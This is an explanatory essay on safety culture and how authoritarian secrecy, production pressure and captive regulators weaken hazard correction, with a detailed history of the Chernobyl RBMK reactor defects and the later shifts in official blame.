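# Safety culture and accidents in the technical organizations of authoritarian states

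## What safety culture means and how a political system can affect it

Safety culture is the set of shared practices and attitudes that determine whether an organization gives safety the attention its hazards require. Engineers and regulators use the term for nuclear plants, airlines, railways, mines and hospitals, where a mistake in routine work can kill people. Governments affect these organizations by deciding, for example, who may publish an accident report, whether an inspector can close a plant, and what happens to an engineer who objects to a deadline. Many writers on Soviet and Chinese disasters argue that political hierarchy, secrecy and pressure to produce make engineering less safe in authoritarian states. If they are right, the same may be true of other hazardous technologies that such states direct, including the most capable AI systems.

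### The concept after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl. The panel expanded on the term in 1988 but left its meaning open, and readers asked for a standard for judging plants. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists cite as INSAG-4, the panel defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, recorded in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is no longer limited to nuclear plants. Writers on AI draw on the same tradition. *A Frontier AI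 Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks to aviation and nuclear power for practices that AI developers could adopt.

INSAG expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions for organizations to ask themselves. The questions include how often production needs interfere with scheduled training, what a maintenance worker would do if a step in a written procedure looked wrong, and who a researcher can appeal to if their first warning has no effect.

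The British psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complained that the definition described an ideal but not how to reach it. He broke the concept into habits that managers can build. In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near-misses. In a just culture, everyone knows what separates an honest error from reckless conduct, and managers punish only the recklessness. In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency to the person on the spot who knows the task best, whatever their rank. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from the reports and carry out the reforms. According to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, no universal definition exists.

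Reason also held that national cultures rest on shared values, which cannot be changed at will, while organizational cultures rest mostly on shared practices, which managers can change. If so, a country with a habit of deference can still have safe airlines and reactors. But several of the practices depend on things only a government can provide. INSAG placed the highest level of safety culture in national legislation. It wanted governments to give regulators enough staff, money and power, protect them from undue interference, and minimize political obstacles to the international exchange of safety information. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), its revised account of the disaster, INSAG judged that the Soviet Union had lacked a strong and independent regulator. It also found a deficit in safety culture throughout Soviet reactor design, operation and regulation. These requirements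 reflect the judgment of senior nuclear experts. INSAG did not compare accident rates between countries that met them and countries that did not.

### What organizations do with bad news

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations into three types by how they handle information, above all information that suggests something is wrong. In a pathological organization, leaders care about personal power, so people hoard information or use it as a weapon, and whoever brings bad news suffers for it. In a bureaucratic organization, people focus on rules and departmental territory. They do not punish the messenger, but a warning travels by the standard channel and may stop at a department whose staff think it is not their concern. In a generative organization, people focus on the mission and take a warning to whoever needs it, across departments if necessary. Westrum's table, which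 Geraghty reproduces in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*, lists messengers as "shot" in pathological organizations, neglected in bureaucratic ones and trained in generative ones. After a failure, people in a pathological organization look for a scapegoat, those in a bureaucratic one seek justice, and those in a generative one look for the fault in the system.

Westrum's types describe organizations rather than states, and he found pathological organizations in democracies too. A political system might, however, change how common each type is. On his account, staff learn what matters from whom their leaders reward and punish. If a plant director owes his post to a superior in the ruling party who wants good news, that preference would influence whom the director rewards and punishes, and therefore what staff learn. This is a plausible extension of Westrum's scheme, not an established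 finding. He acknowledged that even in medicine, one of the fields to which he applied the scheme, there were many case studies but few systematic tests.

Sociologists have also disputed whether good organization can prevent major accidents. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued that some technologies combine interactive complexity (the parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw) with tight coupling (one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in). In such systems small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident, however careful the staff, and extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. A group at Berkeley, which began in the mid-1980s according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, came to a more hopeful view. It studied air traffic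 control and aircraft carriers as examples of high-reliability organizations, which run a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited technical expertise, constant attention to small problems and a readiness to learn. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it at once. Perrow's theory implies that a dictatorship and a democracy running the same reactor face much the same odds of an accident, while the Berkeley view implies that a state in which nobody acts without permission from above gives up one of its main protections.

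Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, thought both camps were wrong to neglect engineering. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. Mines and oil refineries, which he ranked lower, had bad safety records. Air traffic control, the Berkeley group's favourite case, owes much of its safety to designers who deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Risk therefore depends on the specific hazard and design. Politics can influence the design. Leveson and colleagues described the historical uniformity of American power reactors as a political artifact, and a government that chooses a design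 can determine much of the risk before operation begins.

### How an organization corrects a hazard

An organization corrects a hazard through a loop of steps. Someone notices a problem and reports it, a person with the authority to change things acts on the report, somebody else checks that the fix works, and the organization tells everyone who runs the same equipment. Major accidents often have a precursor, an earlier and smaller event that reveals the same fault, and whether anyone uses that warning depends on the loop.

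The loop works only if all five steps succeed, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole loop succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If each succeeds seven times in ten, the figure falls to about 17 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an organization can look tolerable at every step and still leave most of its known faults in place.

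Secrecy makes anomalies harder to recognize, because operators need to know how the machine behaves near its limits to judge whether something is wrong. INSAG wanted training to go beyond procedures for this reason: staff who do not understand a risk may overlook it or take the wrong action. Habit can also dull attention, even where nothing is secret. Sociologists call it normalization of deviance when people gradually accept a departure from a standard because it has not yet caused harm. Secrecy also prevents lessons from one plant from reaching others. INSAG wanted designers to have formal means of telling operators about any finding that might overturn an earlier safety analysis. A state removes those means when it classifies accidents or lets each ministry keep its own accidents secret.

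Fear acts mainly on reporting. Reason listed the ordinary reasons for silence, such as extra work and doubt that management will do anything, and put lack of trust and the fear of reprisals above them. From two successful aviation schemes he drew five conditions for honest reporting:

- protection from discipline, as far as practicable
- confidentiality
- a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish
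- quick and useful feedback
- an easy way to file a report

In the American scheme, pilots send their reports to the space agency NASA, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles punishment. The FAA waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had no violations in the previous five years and sent the report within ten days. NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and more than 30,000 in 1995, an average of over 2,500 a month.

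British Airways made its crews a similar promise. Reports there more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Reason took this as a sign that the approach works. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the airline graded its own reports and other things changed in those years. Still, the figures suggest that a rise in reported incidents need not mean a decline in safety.

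An authoritarian state could easily copy the form and the database, but the promise to protect people who report is harder to copy. Reason warned that reports could stop coming if managers disciplined even one person over a report. British Airways also scans flight recorders for unsafe flying, and when it finds a serious event, a representative of the pilots' union talks to the crew and withholds their names from management. That arrangement needs a union that the employer does not control. A ruler can order officials to leave reporters alone, but without courts or unions to enforce the order, the protection depends on the ruler's continuing interest.

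Targets make managers less likely to act on faults. Fixing a fault may mean stopping the plant, and the manager who stops it is held responsible for that month's lost output, while the accident he prevents never appears in any record. This pressure to sacrifice checks to meet an output target, budget or deadline is called production pressure. INSAG asked plants to tie rewards to safety performance as well as output, and to put safety ahead of the schedule when the two conflict.

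Inspectors are less likely to verify that a safety problem has been fixed when they depend on the organization they inspect. An independent regulator can stop an operation and does not answer to those responsible for its output. An inspector who works for the ministry that must deliver the electricity or coal has a strong incentive to accept a signed form as proof of a repair. INSAG recorded that the Soviet nuclear regulator failed in analysing designs and enforcing rules, and did not function independently.

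When an organization's internal reporting loop fails, a warning can sometimes take another route. A worker may talk to a journalist, a widow may sue, or an opposition politician may demand an inquiry. These outside channels provide redundancy, but Leveson and colleagues pointed out that a common cause can disable a main component and its backup together. If one authority controls the plant, the inspector, the newspaper and the court, its decision to conceal a defect blocks warnings through all four. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect the type of regime to affect safety, but its scope is limited because most faults never reach a newspaper in any country, and engineers correct them inside the organization or not at all.

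### Degrees of authoritarian rule and three separate questions

In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the rulers through free elections, and the rulers face no independent courts or press. These conditions vary in degree. The Soviet Union was authoritarian in both 1937 and 1987, but an engineer who reported a fault ran very different risks in those two years. Openness also varies between industries. A government may let foreign inspectors into its civil airline but not its missile factories, and democracies also keep weapons programs secret. A comparison therefore has to look at the conditions in a particular organization at a particular time, because the type of state is only a rough guide to them.

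"Less safe" also combines three questions that may have different answers. One is whether accidents are more frequent. Answering it requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as tonnes of coal or passenger-kilometres. The count depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of accidents or deaths that enters the official record. A country that records half its accidents looks as safe in official statistics as a country that has half as many and records them all.

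Another question is whether authoritarian governments handle accidents worse once they happen. Such a government may evacuate a town quickly because it can send troops and requisition buses without debate, but it may also delay the order because it doesn't want the town to know about the accident.

The remaining question, about the last step of the loop, is whether engineers elsewhere with the same equipment learned from the accident and changed anything. Learning can fail between countries too. The IAEA's Director General wrote in 1992 that the Three Mile Island accident had led to far-reaching changes and that the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons. A country can learn little from accidents for decades without having a bad accident record, if its designs tolerate errors or it is lucky.

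### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the whole accident record is that the Soviet Union and China industrialized late and fast, from poverty, with technology that was new to them or to everyone. Poor organizations skimp on maintenance and training, hurried ones skip tests, and new machines contain design errors that nobody has had time to find. These conditions would produce accidents under any government, so secrecy and fear might explain very little.

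Reason's airline figures show how hard it is to separate the effect of safety culture from that of wealth. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with at least one death ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Airlines fly similar aircraft with crews trained to similar standards, so the technology varies much less than the risk. Reason concluded that safety culture probably accounts for most of the difference and acknowledged that national and company resources play a part, but he did not calculate how much each contributes. A poor airline may have a bad safety culture because it is poor, so the factor of 42 is also consistent with an economic explanation.

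The two accounts lead to different predictions. If poverty and new technology explain the accident record, accident rates should fall as a country grows richer and its engineers gain experience, even if its politics stay the same, and democracies at the same stage of development should have similar rates. If the political system matters, known faults should go uncorrected more often in authoritarian states than in comparable democracies, even when those states are rich and their technology is mature, and more faults should be corrected when censorship loosens or a regulator gains independence.

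Haste is the hardest factor to attribute to a cause. Late industrializers of every kind hurry, and so do democracies at war or in a race for prestige, which supports the rival explanation. But when a leader sets a deadline for political reasons and no engineer is allowed to say that it is impossible, the regime is causing the haste. A study that treats haste as a separate cause in such cases will understate the regime's responsibility.

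## How secrecy kept known reactor defects from Chernobyl's operators

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the button that was supposed to shut it down. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite core and water cooling. The design was dangerous at low power because steam in the core could speed up the chain reaction, and the shutdown rods could briefly do the same. Soviet engineers had found both defects before the accident, but the control room staff did not know what either could do under that night's conditions.

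The IAEA's 1992 report gives the fullest account of who knew what. It includes an investigation by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. He had been chief engineer at Chernobyl before he joined the state regulator, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which interviewed him, so he had some reason to take the operators' side. But the institutes that designed and supervised the RBMK conceded both defects in their own report, which the IAEA printed alongside his.

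### Why steam sped up the reaction

In a chain reaction, neutrons from one split uranium atom split others. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from holding steady. Power stays constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive, and falls when it is negative. Slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most Western power reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator, so if it boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction fades.

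In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons. Water ran through about 1,660 vertical tubes that held the fuel, and it mainly affected the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer of them. When the water boiled, the graphite kept slowing neutrons but the water absorbed fewer, so more of them split uranium. That produced more heat, which produced more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the change in reactivity for a given change in steam is the void coefficient. A positive coefficient means that steam adds reactivity.

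The size of the effect depended on what else in the core absorbed neutrons. A new RBMK started with about 240 extra absorbers to hold back the fresh fuel, and while these were in place, boiling reduced reactivity slightly. As the fuel burned, operators took the absorbers out. Water then accounted for a larger share of the absorption, so losing it had a larger effect on reactivity. Withdrawing control rods also increased water's share, because the rods absorb neutrons too.

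Soviet engineers measured how the void coefficient changed from 1973 onwards, starting at the first RBMK-1000, Leningrad Unit 1. They expressed it in units of β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay after an atom splits. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. Once reactivity exceeds one β, the reaction can grow on the immediate neutrons alone, too fast for anyone to stop. At Leningrad, the void coefficient was −0.22β with 211 extra absorbers in the core and +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl 4 had one extra absorber in its core on the night of the accident.

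The designers had calculated that if a main pipe burst, reactivity would first rise to +2β and then turn negative as the last water left the core, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 put the rise at +5β, with no self-shutdown. The Shteynberg commission traced the high coefficient to a wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. From 1976 the designers raised the uranium-235 content of the fuel from 1.8 to 2 percent and added a local control system, but the coefficient still approached +5β as the fuel aged.

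All these measurements came from reactors running above half power, where other effects, such as the heating of the fuel, usually kept the reactor stable when power rose. Nobody had calculated or measured the coefficients at lower power, and the designers set no minimum power for operation.

### How the shutdown rods added reactivity

Chernobyl 4 had 211 control rods, most of which entered the core from above. Nearly all carried a graphite section called a displacer, which hung below the neutron absorber on a telescopic link. When an operator raised the absorber out of the core, the displacer, rather than water, filled the space. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so moving a rod with a displacer had a greater effect on the reaction than moving one without.

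The displacer was too short for the core, which was 7 metres high. With the rod fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below. When an operator then ordered an emergency shutdown, or scram, the following happened:

1. The absorber began to enter the top of the core and reduced reactivity there.
2. The displacer moved down with it and pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel.
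3. Graphite now stood where a stronger absorber had been, so reactivity rose in the lower core.
4. The rod suppressed the reaction in the lower core only when the absorber itself had come far enough down.

This brief rise, known as the positive scram effect, was small when many rods were already partly inserted but dangerous when nearly all of them were at the top, because their displacers then descended together. The size of the core added to the danger. Its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors, so a surge at the bottom could grow while the top was shutting down.

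The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to insert fully. Each moved in a narrow channel full of water, which damped its fall. At that speed a displacer needed about three seconds to fill the bottom 1.25 metres. In a 1965 draft, the designers had planned absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core, and 68 emergency rods. In the final version they shortened most of the absorbers to 5 metres and cut the emergency rods to 21, later raised to 24.

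### The margin that operators could not see

Engineers summed up the position of the rods in one figure, the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the equivalent number of rods still in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that a scram worked well with a margin of about 30 rods. With 15, it removed less than one β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. A low margin also made the void coefficient more positive, so both defects got worse as the margin fell.

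Nobody had explained this to the operators. The plant's procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power and an immediate shutdown at 15, but they treated the margin as a means of spreading the power evenly across a very large core. They omitted it from the list of important parameters to control at all power levels, and one passage implied that it could fall below 15 during a restart. In documents for a later stage of the plant, the designers gave the absolute minimum as 10.

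The control room had no gauge for the margin either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. An operator who wanted a quicker answer had to read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for an uneven scale and add up the results. The designers had not linked the margin to an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

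The staff broke the 15-rod rule for several hours on 25 April and again before the explosion. The commission assumed that they did so knowingly the first time, and IAEA advisers later criticized several of their decisions. But the operators could not weigh the risk they were taking, because as far as they knew, a low margin made the reactor harder to control and the shutdown button would still work.

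### The last minutes of 26 April

The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that was spinning down after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps running for a short time. They began to reduce power on 25 April, but the electricity grid's controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and they did not resume until 23:10. The drop in power let xenon build up in the core. Xenon is a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, and the operators had to withdraw rods to make up for it. The IAEA report gives the following times for the rest of the night:

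- **00:28.** During a switch between automatic control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. The reason is still unclear.
- **01:03.** The operators had raised power to 200 megawatts by withdrawing more rods. The test plan called for 700, but no rule forbade running at 200.
- **01:03 to 01:07.** They started two more pumps, as the test plan required, so that all eight were running. The water entering the core was now close to boiling, and a small rise in power could produce a great deal of steam low in the core.
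- **01:22:30.** The plant's computer stored a set of readings. Specialists who processed them after the accident found a margin of about eight rods. Nobody in the control room had that figure.
- **01:23:04.** The staff closed the steam valves to the turbine and the test began. Four pumps slowed down with the turbine, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent over about 35 seconds. Power stayed steady.
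- **01:23:40.** An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.
- **01:23:43.** Alarms showed that power was above 530 megawatts and rising fast.
- **01:23:49.** A pressure alarm indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst.
- **01:24.** The reactor control engineer recorded severe shocks in the log. The rods had stopped before they reached the bottom.

The space around the core could withstand steam from two burst channels at once. When more than two burst, the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the other channels apart and jamming the rods.

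The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Shteynberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the test was over and the shift supervisor had simply ordered a shutdown. The recorded data fit this explanation, since they show nothing before 01:23:40 that required an emergency stop.

The physics of the explosion is less certain. By 1991 three Soviet groups had modeled it on computers. All three models showed reactivity rising after the rods began to move, but the surge in power ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and no model reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The design institute argued that something else, such as trouble in the pumps, must also have disturbed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers judged that the rods were probably decisive, but noted that a pump failure or a burst channel could have set off much the same accident because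 of the void coefficient. The evidence therefore firmly supports the conclusion that the design was dangerous, but it is slightly weaker on the exact trigger.

### What the accidents of 1975 and 1982 revealed

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad Unit 1 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The operators had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. Officials announced that the channel had a manufacturing defect.

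In May 1976, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the RBMK's design, set up a commission that recorded unresolved problems with the void effect and the need for a fast shutdown. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. The commission asked the design institute, NIKIET, to check the calculations with the Kurchatov Institute and recommend changes. RBMK reactors received a fast system only after the Chernobyl accident.

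According to the IAEA report, nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real cause of the 1975 accident, and the staff at Chernobyl still did not know it in 1986. This is the strongest evidence in this history that secrecy caused harm. The operators had a different explanation from the ministry's specialists, and it gave them no reason to connect a low margin with danger. A warning about the true cause would have concerned this margin, which the Chernobyl staff let fall too low just over ten years later.

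By 1980, a NIKIET study had found that a lower reactivity margin, more heavily burned fuel and a higher flow of water all made the reactor harder to control, and that low power could badly distort the distribution of heat. All four conditions were present on the night of the accident. NIKIET used the study in a safety analysis for new reactors at Chernobyl, but the operating procedures for Unit 4 did not warn of these effects.

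On 9 September 1982 a fuel channel burst at Chernobyl Unit 1 during a trial run after an overhaul. The next day the KGB (1982), the Soviet security police, reported from Kiev that the break had occurred at 20 percent power and had partly wetted the graphite. The cause was still under investigation. KGB officers expected repairs to take five days and reported no high contamination inside the plant. They marked the message secret and urgent and sent it to KGB offices in Moscow and Kiev, where superiors ordered daily monitoring.

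The IAEA's advisers said the 1982 rupture was one of the events that had revealed major weaknesses in RBMK reactors, and found that it and the 1975 Leningrad accident led to very limited changes at most. The rupture is weaker evidence than the Leningrad accident that anyone concealed a known design defect, because the KGB message describes the damage but not its cause, and Chernobyl's staff obviously knew that a channel had burst at their own plant.

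The KGB returned to the subject eight months later in a secret memorandum by an officer in Moscow. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983) called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country because their first two units had no emergency system for flooding the core after a pipe break, and because builders could not practically add a protective shell to an RBMK. Someone underlined both passages. The memorandum does not list a recipient or any action that followed.

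This document is easy to over-interpret. Samoilov mentioned neither the void coefficient nor the rods, and Unit 4 was not yet operating. The missing shell may have affected how much radioactivity escaped in 1986, but the Shteynberg commission found too little research to determine the size of the effect. The memorandum does show that alarm about the RBMK had reached the KGB. But the officers who collected secrets about reactors could not tell which faults mattered most, and the engineers who could have corrected those faults did not see the KGB's files.

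### The rod tests of 1983

In November and December 1983, engineers ran the first low-power tests on two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Soviet Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4, which later exploded. On both, they measured a fault in which control rods entering from the top could add reactivity.

The commissions in charge of the tests proposed that operators leave more rods partly in the core and that designers remove the water below the displacers. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram could add reactivity after power dropped to half, as it ordinarily does when one turbine stops. Its specialists thought a fuller analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations.

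In February 1984 NIKIET told other organizations and every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and have operators keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The limit never entered the operating procedures, and the rods were not redesigned before the accident. The IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many specialists seem to have believed that the conditions for a serious positive scram would never arise.

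The proposed limit was a poor safeguard in any case. The Shteynberg commission calculated that operators could have complied with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the existing minimum. In 1977, NIKIET's chief designer had proposed inserting shortened rods from below during a scram to offset the effect, but most plants, including Chernobyl 4, never adopted the change. This early proposal suggests that the designers foresaw the problem some years before the tests confirmed it.

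Secrecy explains little of this failure, because the designer circulated the finding. The correction loop broke after engineers noticed and reported the fault, because nobody with authority acted and nobody checked. Money and technical difficulty do not explain the delay very well either. Within six weeks of the explosion, officials announced that RBMK plants would reset the upper stops so that the rods always sat 1.2 metres inside the core, an adjustment they could have ordered in 1984.

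Secrecy still affected how operators would have understood a warning. The commission found that even after the 1984 letter, staff at RBMK plants did not know that the margin determined whether the emergency system worked. The letter may have reached only managers, or it may have stated a limit without explaining the danger. Either way, readers who did not know the real cause of the Leningrad accident had little reason to press the designer for the promised change. This last point is an inference, but it is hard to see who else outside the ministry would have pressed for it.

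The clearest statement about the defects from inside the Kurchatov Institute came only after the explosion. It was from V. P. Volkov, who led the institute's group on the safety and reliability of RBMK plants. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, he gave the institute's director an explanation in which he blamed the control rods and the void coefficient instead of the operators. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. The IAEA documents record no earlier warning under his name, and they attribute the letter of December 1983 to the institute as a whole.

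In a 1987 report, Volkov criticized his own institute for neglecting experiments and giving the designer faulty calculation methods. He also wrote that the Ministry of Power, which ran the plants, had paid too little attention to repeated alarms for rising power after scrams. If he was right, the plants' own records contained signs of the defect, and the ministry missed them without anyone having to hide them. He considered such an accident inevitable, though that is easier to conclude in hindsight.

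### A ministry that checked its own design

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program and much of the civil one. A 1966 decree made it responsible for the RBMK's design, research and fuel, while the Ministry of Power built and operated the plants. The reactor's designer, NIKIET, and its scientific supervisor, the Kurchatov Institute, both answered to the minister of Medium Machine Building. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry employed many of the country's best scientists, and that its complete freedom from outside criticism made it arrogant.

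Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was also a division of this ministry. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and obtain the committee's permission for each one. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth units supplied no list, but the committee approved their safety report in May 1975 anyway. The design therefore had no recorded violations, and nobody worked out how to compensate for the actual ones. The Shteynberg commission later found that the design broke nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, including the requirement that the shutdown system stop the reaction quickly and reliably.

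Production goals had influenced the choice of reactor. When planners compared three types for Chernobyl, the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures. The two ministries approved a gas-cooled design in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to obtain. According to Shteynberg, the government wanted nuclear power to free oil and gas for export, and Soviet factories could not make enough of the large steel vessels that a rival water-cooled reactor required.

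The same priorities affected the shutdown system. The designers wrote that a sudden, complete stop was unacceptable in most emergencies because an RBMK plant supplied so much of the local grid's electricity. They preferred a controlled reduction in power that kept the plant running, and they left several protective tasks to the operators, whose bonuses and penalties favoured meeting the production plan.

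The IAEA's advisers believed that an independent technical review would surely have uncovered the design faults. A review might have found them sooner, but people inside the ministry already knew about them by early 1984. The lack of outside authority probably mattered more. A regulator independent of the ministry could have kept the RBMKs shut down until the designer changed the rods, and it could have told the operators why.

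## How the official blame for Chernobyl shifted

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet specialists and leaders privately discussed both the staff's mistakes and the reactor's faults, but Soviet representatives put nearly all the blame on the staff in public and before foreign experts. The IAEA's advisers accepted the public account that September and corrected it in 1992, after engineers at the Soviet nuclear regulator reopened the case.

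### What Soviet leaders knew by July 1986

Specialists found the likely cause quickly. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute checked 13 possible scenarios in May and June, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions, pump failure and burst pipes. Only one scenario fitted the recorded data. In it, the descending control rods added reactivity, and the void effect turned the rise into a runaway. The institute's written report, approved after Soviet experts had presented their account abroad, still gave the primary cause as an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. But the same report, quoted by the IAEA in 1992, also said it was "fairly obvious" that only the rod explanation did not contradict the data.

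A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, reported to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 3 July. According to the working record of the CPSU Politburo (1986), Shcherbina blamed both the staff's violations and serious design flaws, but said that "these causes are not equivalent" and that the staff's mistakes were the key cause. Shteynberg later remembered the meeting differently, placing it in June and recalling that its conclusions had stressed the designers' errors.

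He still spoke frankly about the reactor, describing the void effect and the fault in the rods, and reported that experts had found the RBMK incompatible with modern safety requirements. Those he named as responsible included the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the Kurchatov Institute, the design institute and two of its designers, Nikolai Dollezhal and Ivan Yemelyanov. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, treats the record as proof that the Politburo knew by July 1986 that the design was at fault. This is correct if "at fault" means partly rather than mainly to blame.

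The ministry's leaders defended the reactor at the meeting. Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister, insisted that it was safe if operators followed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of shifting all the blame onto the people who ran the plant. The minister, Yefim Slavsky, called the accident a "hand-made explosion". Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's former director, said that his staff had trusted the emergency button and that he had not known why the rules required at least 15 rods in the core.

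Chernobyl had 104 emergency shutdowns during the five-year plan that ended in 1985, and Shcherbina attributed 35 of them to negligence by personnel. By his own figures, about two-thirds had some cause other than staff negligence.

On 19 July the Politburo told the public much less, announcing that "gross breaches" of the operating rules by plant workers had caused the accident and that the guilty would stand trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986), the Politburo also dismissed Meshkov, Yemelyanov and the head of the nuclear safety committee. The dismissals suggested that the leadership did not fully believe its own explanation, but the statement, as the newspaper reported it, did not mention a defect in the reactor.

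### The Vienna meeting and the trial

Valery Legasov, a leading scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, presented the Soviet account to the IAEA in Vienna in the last week of August. He had a reputation to protect, since *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records Gorbachev's reminder that Legasov had signed a newspaper article calling nuclear energy a benchmark of safety. At the July Politburo session, though, Legasov had said that he was personally to blame for failing to monitor the RBMK reactor and that its weak spot had been common knowledge for 15 years.

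The 382-page Soviet report disclosed some of the reactor's design problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described the report's heavy emphasis on negligence, but also its list of planned changes to other RBMKs, and experts who had read the report were convinced that the void effect had been decisive. The report's crucial omission was the effect of the shutdown rods, which left readers to assume that pressing the emergency button could only have helped.

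INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, found the account plausible and did not try to develop alternatives. Its report that September, INSAG-1, attributed the accident to a "remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which features of the reactor then amplified. Muellner (2019) points out in *Three Decades after Chernobyl* that "human errors" in the report meant only the operators' errors. The concept of safety culture therefore entered nuclear engineering together with several false charges against the operators.

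Some foreign analysts soon had trouble reproducing the published power surge from the Soviet explanation. When they modeled the accident with the uneven power distribution shown in the Soviet data, the void effect alone was too weak, so they proposed that the control rods had also contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect at an IAEA conference in the autumn of 1987, but their report to the conference still named violations by staff as the primary cause.

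By then the courts had convicted members of the plant's staff. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test program and supervised the test that night, went to prison in December 1986. After the 1987 trial, he and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, received long sentences.

Nobody has fully explained why the delegation in Vienna said less than the Politburo had heard. Shteynberg guesses that the ministry persuaded the government to withhold the true causes to save the industry's reputation. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), a writer for the newspaper *Izvestia* who studied declassified papers concluded that officials had prepared separate "categories of truth" for the East, the West, the IAEA and the Soviet public. Western nuclear companies and regulators also had a reason to accept a story about reckless operators, since they were trying to reassure people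 that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

### How the regulator got the evidence

Inside the Soviet Union, the challenge to the official account began with Alexander Yadrikhinsky, an inspector at the nuclear regulator. He investigated the accident and concluded that its root cause was the designers' flagrant violation of nuclear safety rules. He identified specific errors, above all in the control rods. In 1989 Shteynberg took similar findings to the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev. Malyshev agreed to a formal inquiry but warned that it could have serious political consequences and must rely only on verified information. The commission began work in February 1990.

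Shteynberg's team compared the design and the staff's actions with the rules in force at the time. It needed the plant's instrument recordings and operating logs, but the managers of the Kurchatov Institute and the design institute NIKIET refused to hand them over. Criminal investigators had collected the same material for the trial, and the deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let the team use it. The papers were radioactive, so the court kept them in a separate room, where the team worked and made copies. The team also had the data from Chernobyl's computer, which specialists had decoded on a similar machine at the Smolensk plant.

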